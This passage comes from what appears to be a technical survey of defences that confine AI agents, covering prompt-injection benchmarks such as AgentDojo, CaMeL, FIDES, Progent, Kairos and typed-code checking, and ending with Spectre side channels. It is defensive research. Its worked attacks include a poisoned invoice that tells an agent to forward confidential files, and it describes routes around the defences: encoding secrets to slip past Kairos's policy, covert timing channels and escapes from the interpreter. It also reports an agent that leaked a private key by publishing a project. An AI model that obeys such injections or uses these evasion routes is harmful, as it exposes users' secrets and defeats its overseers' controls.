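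*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) cites Ubuntu's decision to disable eBPF by default for unprivileged users. A system with that setting doesn't depend on the verifier alone to stop a hostile user.

Two other projects keep the verifier and add proofs for the cases it can't settle. When a check fails, the kernel writes down the conditions under which the program would go wrong. For the 800-byte buffer, these are:

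0 ≤ n ≤ 800 and n + (800 − n) > 800

The sum is always 800, so the conditions can't both hold. A solver outside the kernel proves this in 33 steps and 852 bytes, mostly to deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The kernel checks the proof and admits the program. Cai and colleagues report that the two projects got the verifier to accept thousands of safe programs it had previously rejected.

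The kernel now depends on the proof checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C in one of these projects. When Cai and colleagues tried to verify it, they found 13 bugs. The checker accepted some steps without examining them, applied rules that were mathematically wrong, and in places accessed memory incorrectly. A forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program.

Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the failure conditions are impossible. They also proved that it uses memory safely and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. It gave the same verdicts as the old checker on 1,588 real program files, loading 1,226 and rejecting 362, and it checked certificates 1.3 times faster. The trusted base still includes the part of the verifier that writes down the failure conditions, the C compiler, and several smaller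 pieces.

Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the proofs, two of which total more than 65,000 lines. Cai and colleagues didn't have to trust these AI systems, because the proof assistant Lean checked every step. The same division of labour would suit an agent, since a model could look for the proof and the host would only have to check it.

### Tracking capabilities in an agent's code

Odersky and colleagues apply static checking to agents with a system called TACIT. The model writes its actions in Scala 3, a typed language that normally runs on the Java virtual machine, and TACIT compiles each snippet before running it. The invoice snippet would look like this:

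```scala
val text = readInvoice("INV-7")
val amount = text.split("£")(1).toInt
mail.send(s"Total: £$amount")
val key = open("mail.key").read()
```

Here `mail` is a capability that can send only to the accounts department. The harness provides no function called `open`, so the compiler stops with the error "Not found: value open". None of the four lines runs, so this time the message doesn't go out.

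Any typed language would catch that. TACIT also uses an experimental Scala feature, capture checking, which records in a function's type the capabilities it can use. A function that takes text and uses `mail` has the type `String ->{mail} Unit`, where `Unit` means it returns nothing useful. The type `String -> Unit`, without braces, is for pure functions, which use no capabilities and so can't print, write a file or contact a server.

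Confidential data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. The snippet can't open the wrapper, but it can call `map` to apply a function to the contents, and `map` accepts only pure functions. Suppose the poisoned invoice persuades the model to mail out the text of a confidential one:

```scala
val text: Classified[String] = readInvoice("INV-8")
text.map { t => mail.send(t) }
```

The compiler would reject it with a message like those that Odersky and colleagues collected from real runs:

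```
Found:    (t: String) ->{mail} Unit
Required: String -> Unit
Note that capability `mail` cannot flow into capture set {}.
```

The snippet can still use `map` to extract the amount as a wrapped number. The firm could provide a trusted host function that takes a wrapped number and emails it to the accounts department. The clerk would then get the total, whereas the two-state automaton would have blocked the email once the snippet had read a confidential invoice.

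Wrapping also handles the snippet that sent "Received" or "Noted" depending on the amount. Any choice based on the amount has to happen inside `map`, so the chosen word is wrapped too. The compiler checks the code for every value the invoice might contain, while a monitor watches only a single run.

Several further measures close gaps around the types:

- A capability for reading files works only inside a given block of code, and the compiler rejects any result that would carry it out of the block.
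- "Safe mode" bans language features that could make the compiler lose track of a capability, such as unchecked type conversions and reflection, which looks up parts of a program by name as it runs.
- When a snippet prints a wrapped value, the user's terminal shows the contents, while the model gets only `Classified(****)`.
- If a task needs a language model to read confidential text, for example to summarise it, a trusted local model does so and returns a wrapped answer.

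Some rules still need checks at run time. A snippet may compute a file's path while it runs, so TACIT checks during execution that the path is inside the permitted directory.

Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents leak secrets by giving them a software project with a directory of API keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 legitimate tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 malicious requests from the user, some of which impersonated an authority such as a system administrator. The table shows how often the agent's output contained no secrets.

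| Model | Trials | Secrets wrapped | Secrets as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |

The injections were weak enough that even unprotected agents resisted nearly all of them, so the malicious requests are the more informative comparison. There are only 11 of these, but MiniMax revealed secrets in eight when it had no protection beyond its training. The attacks were meant to persuade a model to reveal secrets, and Odersky and colleagues describe no attempts to find flaws in the compiler. The perfect scores are therefore good evidence that the wrapper works as intended, but they provide little evidence about what flaws a skilled attacker could find.

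Wrapping didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks with wrapping and 83.3% without it, perhaps because the unwrapped agent often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user.

Odersky and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, and ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high. One injection succeeded in about 1,900 trials, and only because the agent quoted a public hotel review containing the attacker's recommendation. They describe the share of tasks completed as comparable to that of the experimental agent CaMeL, but o4-mini-high completed far fewer of the office tasks with TACIT (52.9%) than with CaMeL (81.4%).

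### LACUNA and all-or-nothing actions

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, moves the check inside a running program. A developer writes `agent[Int]("add up this month's invoices")` where the program needs a number. When execution reaches this call, LACUNA sends the model the request, the surrounding code and a list of the available variables and functions. The model returns Scala code, which LACUNA inserts at that point and compiles under the same rules as the rest of the program. LACUNA runs the code only if it is certain to produce an `Int` when it finishes normally. Otherwise, it sends the compiler's errors back to the model and retries, up to a set limit.

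LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from an account balance of 100, then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects all of the code, so the balance stays at 100. Python would have changed the balance before anyone noticed the mistake, and a retry might have subtracted another 50.

This guarantee covers only code that the compiler rejects. If the code compiles but the mail server fails halfway through, the effects of the steps it has already run remain. The model's code can also contain further `agent` calls, which LACUNA fills in and checks only when the program reaches them. By then the outer code may already have sent a message, so a task with nested calls isn't all-or-nothing.

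The functions and variables available at a given point in the program act as the model's permissions there. With capture checking on, if no network capability is available at that point, the code the model writes there can't send anything, even if the model is following an injected instruction. Zhao and colleagues also recommend safe mode, because without it the code could use reflection or start an outside process.

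Zhao and colleagues first tested the compiler on about 400 hand-made combinations of program and snippet, and it classified all of them correctly. Eight of the 1,898 AgentDojo injections succeeded, seven of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They explain that an attacker can still steer a model into misusing a capability that its task needs.

### Whether models can write code that passes

Rejecting a snippet prevents it from doing harm but also from doing the task. Both groups tested agents on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles simulated customer-service conversations. TACIT's developers also used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. The table compares the share of tasks that agents solved with ordinary tool calls and with checked Scala.

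| System | Model | Tasks | Tool calls | Checked Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | gpt-oss-120b | airline | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| | | retail | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| | MiniMax M2.5 | airline | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| | | retail | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| | | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | airline | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| | | retail | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| LACUNA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | four customer-service domains | 90.0% | 76.0% |
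| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | same | 33.2% | 29.1% |

With TACIT, the checks imposed little or no burden. Between 0.3% and 8% of snippets needed a retry, and one or two attempts usually fixed them. Odersky and colleagues think the typed interface helped because models could see exactly what each function returns.

LACUNA did worse, scoring 76.0%, which is 14 percentage points below ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", but the drop is large. The two systems' results aren't directly comparable, since they used different models and LACUNA attempted each task only once. LACUNA's models also had a harder job, because their code had to fit into a running program and draw on earlier turns of the conversation. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's snippets on retail tasks. For Gemini, it rejected 3.2% on retail and 89% on telecom, where most of the model's turns made no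 progress.

With LACUNA, DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly answered 27.1% of the 830 difficult research questions in BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 26.2%, and GPT-5.4 mini answered 9.2%. The compiler rejected 8.6% of snippets, and two-thirds of questions needed no retry. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the checks did not reduce accuracy on this benchmark, but they give no comparison with an unchecked agent.

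These were mostly small, cheap models, and Scala is rarer than Python in training data, so stronger models would probably have less trouble. Compilation adds little time. TACIT checks a typical snippet in under a second, and *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that capture checking takes less than 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library. The main burden of a rejection is that the model has to generate another response. This is much less work than a rejection by the eBPF verifier can create, since a person may have to rewrite a correct program until it passes.

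### How far to trust the checker

A static check is only as reliable as its checker, and both agent systems depend on a large one. TACIT's trusted base includes the Scala compiler, the runtime, the local model and a library of about 1,000 lines. Machine-checked proofs cover the core of capture checking but not yet safe mode, and they concern the type system's design rather than the compiler's code. Library authors can also mark a module as safe without verification, and a mistake would undermine the guarantee for every snippet that uses the module.

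A general-purpose compiler used to check agent code may have bugs that let unsafe programs through. Linux's eBPF verifier and its proof checker are both more specialised than such a compiler, and both had bugs of this kind. An adversarial model could also use the compiler's error messages to look for them. A harness can limit retries and record repeated attempts to use a capability the policy denies.

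Even a perfect compiler would not prevent every leak. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantees, so a function inside `map` could reveal that an invoice is large by running for longer. If the harness lets a snippet start an outside program, the type system can't control what that program does. Odersky and colleagues recommend also running TACIT inside a sandbox, which would contain a snippet that escapes through a flaw in the runtime. The sandbox alone wouldn't be enough, since an agent allowed to read a secret file and contact a cloud model can send the file's contents to the model without leaving the sandbox.

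## Controlled experiments with sandboxed agents

TACIT and LACUNA used AgentDojo to measure how often injected instructions succeed. Several other groups have used the same benchmark to test harnesses that check each tool call. They usually run an agent with and without a defence, then count the tasks it completes and the attacks that succeed. Some also report how much time or how many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) the defence adds.

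### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four groups of applications. In each test, an agent gets a request from its user, such as paying a bill, and tools that can read and change a simulated mailbox or bank account. An attacker has placed an instruction somewhere in the data the agent will read. The benchmark combines every user task with every attacker's goal in the same group:

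| Applications | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has grown since then. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives its size as over 900 combinations, so two papers that report a percentage "on AgentDojo" may have used different attacks.

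Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the simulated applications afterwards, for instance to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report the share of tasks the agent completes, both with and without an attack, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

The main attack is a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it addressed the model and the user by their correct names. A simple defence cut the success rate to 7.5%. Before the agent reads any data, the model picks the tools it needs for the task, and the harness removes the rest. But in 17% of the cases, the tools the task needs are also enough to carry out the attack. The invoice agent has this problem, since it can't mail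 the total without `send_mail`. To protect it, the harness has to control what goes into each call.

### CaMeL and the poisoned invoice

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a Python program to carry it out. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its source and the people who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call.

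For the clerk's request, the privileged model might write this:

```python
total = 0
for number in list_invoices("this month"):
    text = read_invoice(number)
    amount = ask_reader("What is the amount due?", text, int)
    total = total + amount
send_mail("accounts", f"Total: £{total}")
```

Here `list_invoices` is an extra host function, and `ask_reader` passes a question and some text to the quarantined model and accepts only a whole number in reply. As the program runs, the interpreter keeps a record like this:

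| Value | Source | May read it |
|---|---|---|
| `"accounts"` | the clerk's request | anyone |
| `text` of the poisoned invoice | the attacker | clerk, accounts department |
| `amount` from that invoice | the attacker, through the quarantined model | clerk, accounts department |
| `total` | everyone who sent an invoice | clerk, accounts department |

When the loop reaches the poisoned invoice, the quarantined model reads the instruction to forward the other invoices to an outside address. The instruction may well mislead the model, but the model can't send anything, and its answer has to be a number. The privileged model never receives the instruction, and the program has no line that forwards invoices. At the last line, the interpreter checks that the recipient came from the clerk and that the accounts department is allowed to read the total. Both are true, so it sends the message. The most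 the attacker can do is supply a false amount, which makes the total wrong.

The tags matter more if the clerk asks the agent to send a receipt to the address printed on each invoice. The program must then take the recipient from the invoice, so the attacker can choose it. The tag marks the address as untrusted, so the interpreter can apply a policy that blocks the call or requires the clerk's approval.

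### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), by the developers of a rival system of the same name, reports tests of CaMeL on all 629 cases. With GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases with CaMeL and 47.0% without it. But when nobody was attacking, the agent completed only 38.0% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 82.7% without it. Results with Qwen3.6-35B were similar, with 0.4% of attacks succeeding against CaMeL and the agent completing 40.4% of its tasks, compared with 87.0% without CaMeL.

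These completion rates probably understate what CaMeL can do with a user present. Hempel and colleagues ran every defence without a person to approve blocked actions, so any wrongly blocked call could cause a task to fail. The model also seems to matter a lot, since o4-mini-high did far better with CaMeL on AgentDojo's office tasks in the TACIT comparison.

CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, according to figures that Hempel and colleagues cite from its developers. Some tasks don't fit its design. If the clerk asks the agent to deal with whatever the latest emails require, the privileged model can't write the program without knowing what those emails say. Hempel and colleagues therefore left CaMeL out of a test with open-ended tasks.

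Fixing the program in advance doesn't close every channel:

- The quarantined model can return a false value. If the answer is free text, such as a summary for the accounts department, the attacker can influence all of it.
- The choice of calls can reveal data, like the earlier choice between "Received" and "Noted". An example is a program that looks up an exchange rate only for large invoices. The interpreter can prevent this by treating everything inside the branch as confidential, but it will then refuse some harmless lookups.
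- The timing of calls can carry information, as in Lampson's covert channels.
- Error messages can carry the attacker's text. If the privileged model is to repair a program that failed, it has to learn what went wrong without seeing any text from the invoice.

### FIDES and labels in an ordinary agent loop

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last, as ordinary agents do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES labels every message and tool result as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Only those who may read both of two values may read a result that combines them. If a clerk and the accounts department may read one invoice, and the accounts department and a director may read another, only the accounts department may read the total of the two invoices.

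With labels alone, the harness would have to block `send_mail` once the model had read one untrusted invoice, because it would have to treat everything the model did next as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the model only their names. The model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing the contents, or have a second model without tools extract information from it. The first model can also open the variable to read its contents, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

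FIDES can also restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. An attacker who controls one bit can't do much with it, so a policy might still let the main model act after seeing the answer. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on. The checks also stopped every attack on an ordinary agent with labels but no variables, so the benefit of variables is in the number of tasks completed:

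| Agent, using GPT-4o without attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed 50% of tasks, averaged over the four groups. That was 8 points more than the ordinary agent with the same checks, but 34 points less than the ordinary agent without them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. Some of the losses were intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

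The figure of zero successful attacks counts only attacks that violated the policy, so an attacker may still have achieved something the policy allowed. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES with checks, and 14 against a simpler version that never opens its variables. Costa and colleagues inspected these and reclassified them all. In some, the harness had blocked the call, but the benchmark still counted the attack as a success. Others, such as attacks that only changed the text of an answer, broke none of the policy's rules.

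FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, meaning that confidential data doesn't flow directly to anyone not allowed to read it. An observer can still learn a little from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Preventing this would require banning almost every outside call after the agent had read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive. Their model doesn't cover timing.

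### Progent's rules for tool calls

Progent leaves the agent as it is and puts a list of rules between it and its tools. The rules for the invoice request could be:

```
allow read_invoice  if number is on this month's list
allow send_mail     if to = "accounts"
```

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any tool call that matches no rule. A model writes the first rules from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent gathers information. For example, after one tool returns a colleague's account name, the model may propose a rule that limits messages to that account. A prompt injection could also cause the model to propose a rule that permits the attack.

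A solver therefore compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval. However badly an injection misleads the model, the permissions can't grow without that approval.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of Progent's rules, 1.0% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, compared with 39.9% without Progent. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues say that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In these runs, Progent automatically approved every proposed expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user. Its guarantee about permissions therefore had no effect, and the results mostly reflect how well GPT-4o writes rules. When a careful person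 reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so that person would have had little to review.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent doesn't address attacks on the agent's written answers and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Shi and colleagues concede the first point and leave text-only attacks to other defences. Progent also can't stop a code snippet that reads the mail key from memory and bypasses `send_mail`, because the snippet makes no tool call for Progent to check.

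### Authority for each part of a call

A rule about the recipient may not be enough if an attacker can affect other parts of the call. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), the host needs a separate justification for each part that matters. For instance, an error log may supply the path of a file to repair once trusted code has checked that the path is valid, but the log's contents can't determine which tool is used or whether the repair is approved. The agent can still quote the log in a comment, but any other program that later reads and acts on the comment must treat it as untrusted again.

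The host also checks whether the call should happen at all. An invoice might cause the agent to send the same message 50 times without changing the recipient. Each call therefore uses up a permission that the host ties to that exact action. For payloads such as code patches, the permission covers the exact change to the files, so a patch altered after approval won't run.

Santos-Grueiro ran 720 AgentDojo episodes and 400 in which an agent worked on a code repository. No unauthorised action got past the check in the protected runs. The agent completed 231 of the 400 repository tasks safely. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the host couldn't parse the model's output, 61 had no authorised change, and 35 ran with authority but didn't complete the task. The AgentDojo episodes yielded 199 safe completions, but this total covers six defence conditions and isn't a completion rate for the system.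 Santos-Grueiro warns against averaging the results, since they measure different things.

The zero here shows that the checking code enforced its policy in these runs, which is different from what AgentDojo's attack success rate measures. An attacker could still benefit from an action that the policy wrongly allowed. This is a practical concern because a review of the policies for 24 kinds of action initially found 18 problems, including cases where ordinary text counted as approval. The tests did include violations for the check to stop, since four models proposed 45 unauthorised values and 16 calls that shouldn't have happened when they wrote 240 actions freely.

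### Haven and the code behind the tools

All these checks can fail if a tool does something its description leaves out. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file, as described, but also sends the file's length to a metrics service. A policy engine that relies only on the description would approve the call.

Haven, a prototype by Adam and colleagues at Brown University, restricts what a tool can do on each call. A program analyses the tool's code before use and lists every effect it could have, such as writing a file or contacting a server. This list is necessarily broad, because the analysis can show that a tool writes files but not which ones if the path arrives with the request. The tool's developer therefore wraps each such operation in a small sandbox, which gets its limits from the client with every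 call. The analysis also checks that the developer hasn't left out a sandbox or changed its limits. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the client still needs proof that the server is running the code that was analysed.

Adam and colleagues tried this on one real tool server, where it confirmed correct uses of the sandboxes and found unprotected operations. They call the experiments preliminary, and the results can't be compared with an attack success rate. But the method examines a part of the trusted computing base that the other systems rely on without checking. In the invoice agent, it would examine the code inside `send_mail`.

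The experiments also produced a leak without an attacker. Claude 4.5 Haiku copied a configuration file containing a private key into a new project and later published the project with the key in it. Each step was a reasonable response to the user's request. A fixed rule could prevent this leak only by banning copying or publishing, and users would soon switch off such a rule.

### Kairos and decisions that wait

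Sometimes the harness can't determine whether an action is harmful until it observes what follows. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent setting up a code repository from a web guide. The guide includes a step that installs a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a change to the repository's history. Many legitimate guides include such a step, so refusing all hooks would break ordinary work, but allowing this one could leave an attacker's script behind.

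Kairos writes the hook to a temporary copy of the files and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a change, the hook runs and tries to send a private key to an outside server, but the policy blocks the transfer. A separate model, which decides cases the policy can't, can then use this as evidence to discard the hook as well. This is a practical use of edit automata's ability to suppress an action and insert it later, which Ligatti and colleagues studied. If the agent needs a reply before it can continue, Kairos either gives it a stand-in reply or makes the decision immediately.

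Kairos reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7% with GPT-4.1. The agent completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack, about the same as the undefended agent's 82.7%. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse every uncertain action instead, attack success hardly changed, but task completion fell to 42.7%. As with FIDES, a strict policy provided the security, and other mechanisms recovered some of the lost task completion. Kairos used 17.7% more tokens in ordinary runs and 33.6% more under attack.

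Kairos did less well on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks. Attacks succeeded in 1.7% of cases, compared with 37.8% for the undefended agent, but the agent under attack completed 37.1% of its tasks instead of 55.5%. Later steps often depended on an action that Kairos was still holding. Progent let equally few attacks succeed but completed only 6.7% of tasks even when it was not under attack.

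Kairos normally runs the agent in a small virtual machine, so it relies on hardware separation, but the benchmark runs didn't use that machine. AgentDojo's tools are simulated objects in memory, and an adapter translated each call into the events that Kairos would normally receive at the boundary. The results therefore apply to Kairos's policy and deciding model, not to the strength of the virtual machine.

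### Which figures can be compared

| System | Test and model | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Tasks completed when not attacked, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, run by Hempel and colleagues | AgentDojo, 629 cases, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 0.2% | 82.7% → 38.0% |
| Progent, run by Hempel and colleagues | same | 47.0% → 11.5% | 82.7% → 78.2% |
| Kairos | same | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
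| Progent, run by Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo without two goals, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | little change |
| FIDES | AgentDojo with 36 goals, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 attacks | 84% → 50% |
| Context-to-Execution Integrity | AgentDojo, 720 episodes, several models | no unauthorised actions observed | no comparable figure |

Only the first three rows give a direct comparison. Kairos's developers ran those tests once per configuration and had an obvious interest in the outcome.

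Differences in scoring could explain most of the 10.5-point gap between Progent's two results. Shi and colleagues left out two travel goals in which the attacker only wants the agent to prefer a particular hotel. Each goal is paired with 20 user tasks, so this removed 40 of the 629 cases, or 6.4%. They also corrected by hand the results for one Slack goal, which appears in another 21 cases, because the benchmark counts an attempt at it as a success even if the harness blocks it. Together, these 61 cases could add up to 9.7 points to Progent's score. The two tests also used different models, so the scoring differences may explain much less of the gap.

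### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in these tests mostly use fixed wording, so a defence can do well without being secure. A filter that deleted AgentDojo's standard attack message would score perfectly but miss a reworded version. Debenedetti and colleagues made this point when they released the benchmark, and urged others to add attacks designed for each new defence. Even choosing the best of four existing messages for each case raised attack success by about 10 points.

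Running more cases doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker will look for wording that works rather than choose attacks at random. If none of 629 randomly chosen attacks succeeded, we could say with 95% confidence that the success rate for random attacks of that kind is below about 0.5%, but a deliberate attacker could succeed more often.

AutoDojo, an extension of the benchmark, imitates this search. A model rewrites each injection over six rounds, learning each time only whether the attack succeeded. Hempel and colleagues give results for 389 cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

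| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4% |
| Marking untrusted text as data | 46.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each result | 36.3% |
| A model trained to detect injections | 15.4% |
| Kairos | 8.8% |
| Progent | 7.7% |

The defences that only changed the text the model sees did worst, and the two that restrict actions did best. Kairos's 8.8% is about three times its rate on the fixed attacks, though the agent's model and the tasks also changed. The attacks that succeeded against it targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, and Kairos's deciding model treated the document's instructions as the user's.

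Hempel and colleagues treat 8.8% as a lower bound, because a real attacker might know the policy and the deciding model and could optimise against both. Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, including one that told the model to add the attacker's tools to the rules, and found only a marginal increase in successful attacks. Both teams tested their own defences, and someone paid to break the systems might have tried harder.

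Some guarantees hold for any wording, because they follow from what the program around the model can do:

| System | What no injected text can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | add a tool call that the program doesn't contain | the interpreter works correctly, and the privileged model sees no untrusted text |
| FIDES | send labelled data directly to a forbidden reader | the labels are right |
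| Progent | widen the agent's permissions without approval | every action goes through Progent |
| Context-to-Execution Integrity | fill a protected part of a call without authority | the policy and its checking code are right |
| Kairos | make an action take effect before Kairos releases it | the virtual machine holds |

These guarantees are worth more than a low attack rate because better prompts can't defeat them, but they are narrower than users may expect. For example, Kairos is guaranteed to make a decision on every action, but the decision may be wrong.

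### The interpreter's own integrity

Every condition in that table assumes that the confining software works, which these experiments hardly test. AgentDojo checks for changes in simulated mailboxes, bank accounts and similar data. If a snippet broke out of an interpreter and read the harness's memory, the benchmark would record a successful attack only if the snippet then changed that data.

These tests also use the wrong kind of attacker for testing a sandbox. The attacker writes text that a model will read, and the model is assumed to serve the user. Costa and colleagues explicitly state that they trust the model. In CaMeL, the only code that reaches the interpreter comes from a model that has read nothing but the user's request, so an injection can't propose code that might exploit a flaw in the interpreter. This is a strength of the design, but it means that the 0.2% figure is almost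 no evidence of how well the interpreter would contain hostile code. If the privileged model had an aim its operator didn't set, it could write any program, and only the interpreter and the policy would restrict what that program did.

Hempel and colleagues also consider a fully hostile agent, but claim less protection against it. Kairos tracks values by matching text, so an agent can get a secret past the policy by encoding it first. They promise only that the agent's actions will still pass through Kairos, and they exclude covert channels and escapes from the virtual machine.

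Pydantic's contests for Monty came closer to the right experiment because entrants attacked the interpreter itself. In a controlled version, researchers would place a secret in the host's memory, give a capable model the interpreter's source code and a fixed number of attempts, and report how many attempts each escape took.

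## Laboratory attacks through the processor

A contest like Pydantic's tests the interpreter's code, but even a bug-free interpreter could still leak the mail key. Its checks, and the proofs about such checks, rely on the processor carrying out the program's instructions with no other effects that a guest can observe. Real processors also do work that the program doesn't specify, and this work has effects that a guest can observe.

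### Guessing past a bounds check

A processor can compare two numbers much faster than it can fetch them from main memory. Instead of waiting for the data, it predicts the result of the comparison from earlier results and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the work and takes the other path. According to *Spectre Attacks* (2018), people had assumed that wrong predictions posed no security risk because the processor returns to its earlier state.

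But the processor leaves the data it fetched while running ahead in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A program can read cached data a few nanoseconds sooner than other data.

Suppose the invoice guest is a WebAssembly program with 1 MiB of memory, and the engine compares every index with that limit. After using many valid indexes, the guest uses one far beyond the limit. The processor predicts that the index is valid, reads a byte of the mail key, and uses the byte to determine which of several locations to load into the cache. Then the comparison finishes and the processor discards the byte. The guest never receives it, but can infer its value by timing later reads to see which location is in the cache.

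This kind of attack, called Spectre, works even though the engine's check is correct and the guest breaks no sandbox rule. Spectre matters most when guest and host share an address space, because the guest's code can then form an address for any of the host's secrets. If they run in separate processes, the guest's page tables normally have no entry for those secrets. The simplest microcontrollers don't execute instructions speculatively, so Spectre is mainly a problem for agents on ordinary computers and servers.

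### The V8 engineers' conclusion

McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) built Spectre attacks and defences for V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Chrome. In *Spectre is here to stay*, they concluded that these attacks defeat "all language-enforced confidentiality" on current hardware and that no known software defence is comprehensive. They argued that in most languages with any sort of clock, someone can write a procedure that obeys the language's rules and still reveals any chosen bit of the process's memory. Their attacks leaked over 1,000 bytes a second from C++ and over 10 from JavaScript with a coarse clock.

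This is a serious problem for designs like Singularity, which relied on a safe language to keep processes apart. It also affects interpreters. An interpreter's main loop repeatedly jumps to the code for the next instruction, and McIlroy and colleagues list the processor's guesses about those jumps as another weakness. But their demonstrations used C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly, so they don't show whether a snippet in a slower interpreter such as Monty could leak data, or how fast.

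Spectre lets a guest read memory but not change it, because the processor discards any writes it made while following a wrong prediction. The invoice snippet couldn't use Spectre to alter the recipient check.

The V8 team first added defences to the code that V8 generates. One engineer later wrote an optimization that accidentally removed some of them. The millions of lines of C++ in the rest of the browser would have needed defences too, so the Chrome team switched to putting different websites in different processes, which is called site isolation. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* describes the aim as getting other sites' data out of the attacker's address space. Firefox also separates sites this way.

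This change affects developers who embed V8 in other programs. According to V8's *Untrusted code mitigations*, V8 disables its in-process defences by default on platforms that are expected to use separate processes. A harness that runs a model's JavaScript in the harness's own process could therefore have neither protection.

### Masks and hardened WebAssembly

One of V8's defences keeps the index valid even when the processor guesses wrong:

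```
ok = 1 if index < length, otherwise 0
if ok:
    read array[index * ok]
```

If the index is 5,000 and the length is 100, `ok` is 0. A processor that wrongly runs ahead to the last line then reads element 0 instead of element 5,000. When the index is valid, the multiplication leaves it unchanged. Wahbe and colleagues' address masking has the same advantage over their segment matching, because the processor always applies the mask but can run ahead before a comparison finishes.

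McIlroy and colleagues extended the masks to other safety checks. They proved, for a simplified processor, that a wrongly predicted branch could then read only what the program could have read anyway. But processors also predict the destination of a jump, which may be code without masks, and whether a read depends on an earlier write. If that last prediction is wrong, the read may return an out-of-date value. The V8 engineers wrote that attacks exploiting this defeated "everything we could think of".

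*Swivel* (Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues, 2021) describes a compiler that also handles jumps. The compiler divides a WebAssembly program into blocks of straight-line code and masks every memory access within them. Control can leave a block only at its end, and only to enter another block. If the processor guesses wrong while running the guest's own code, it therefore still accesses only the guest's memory.

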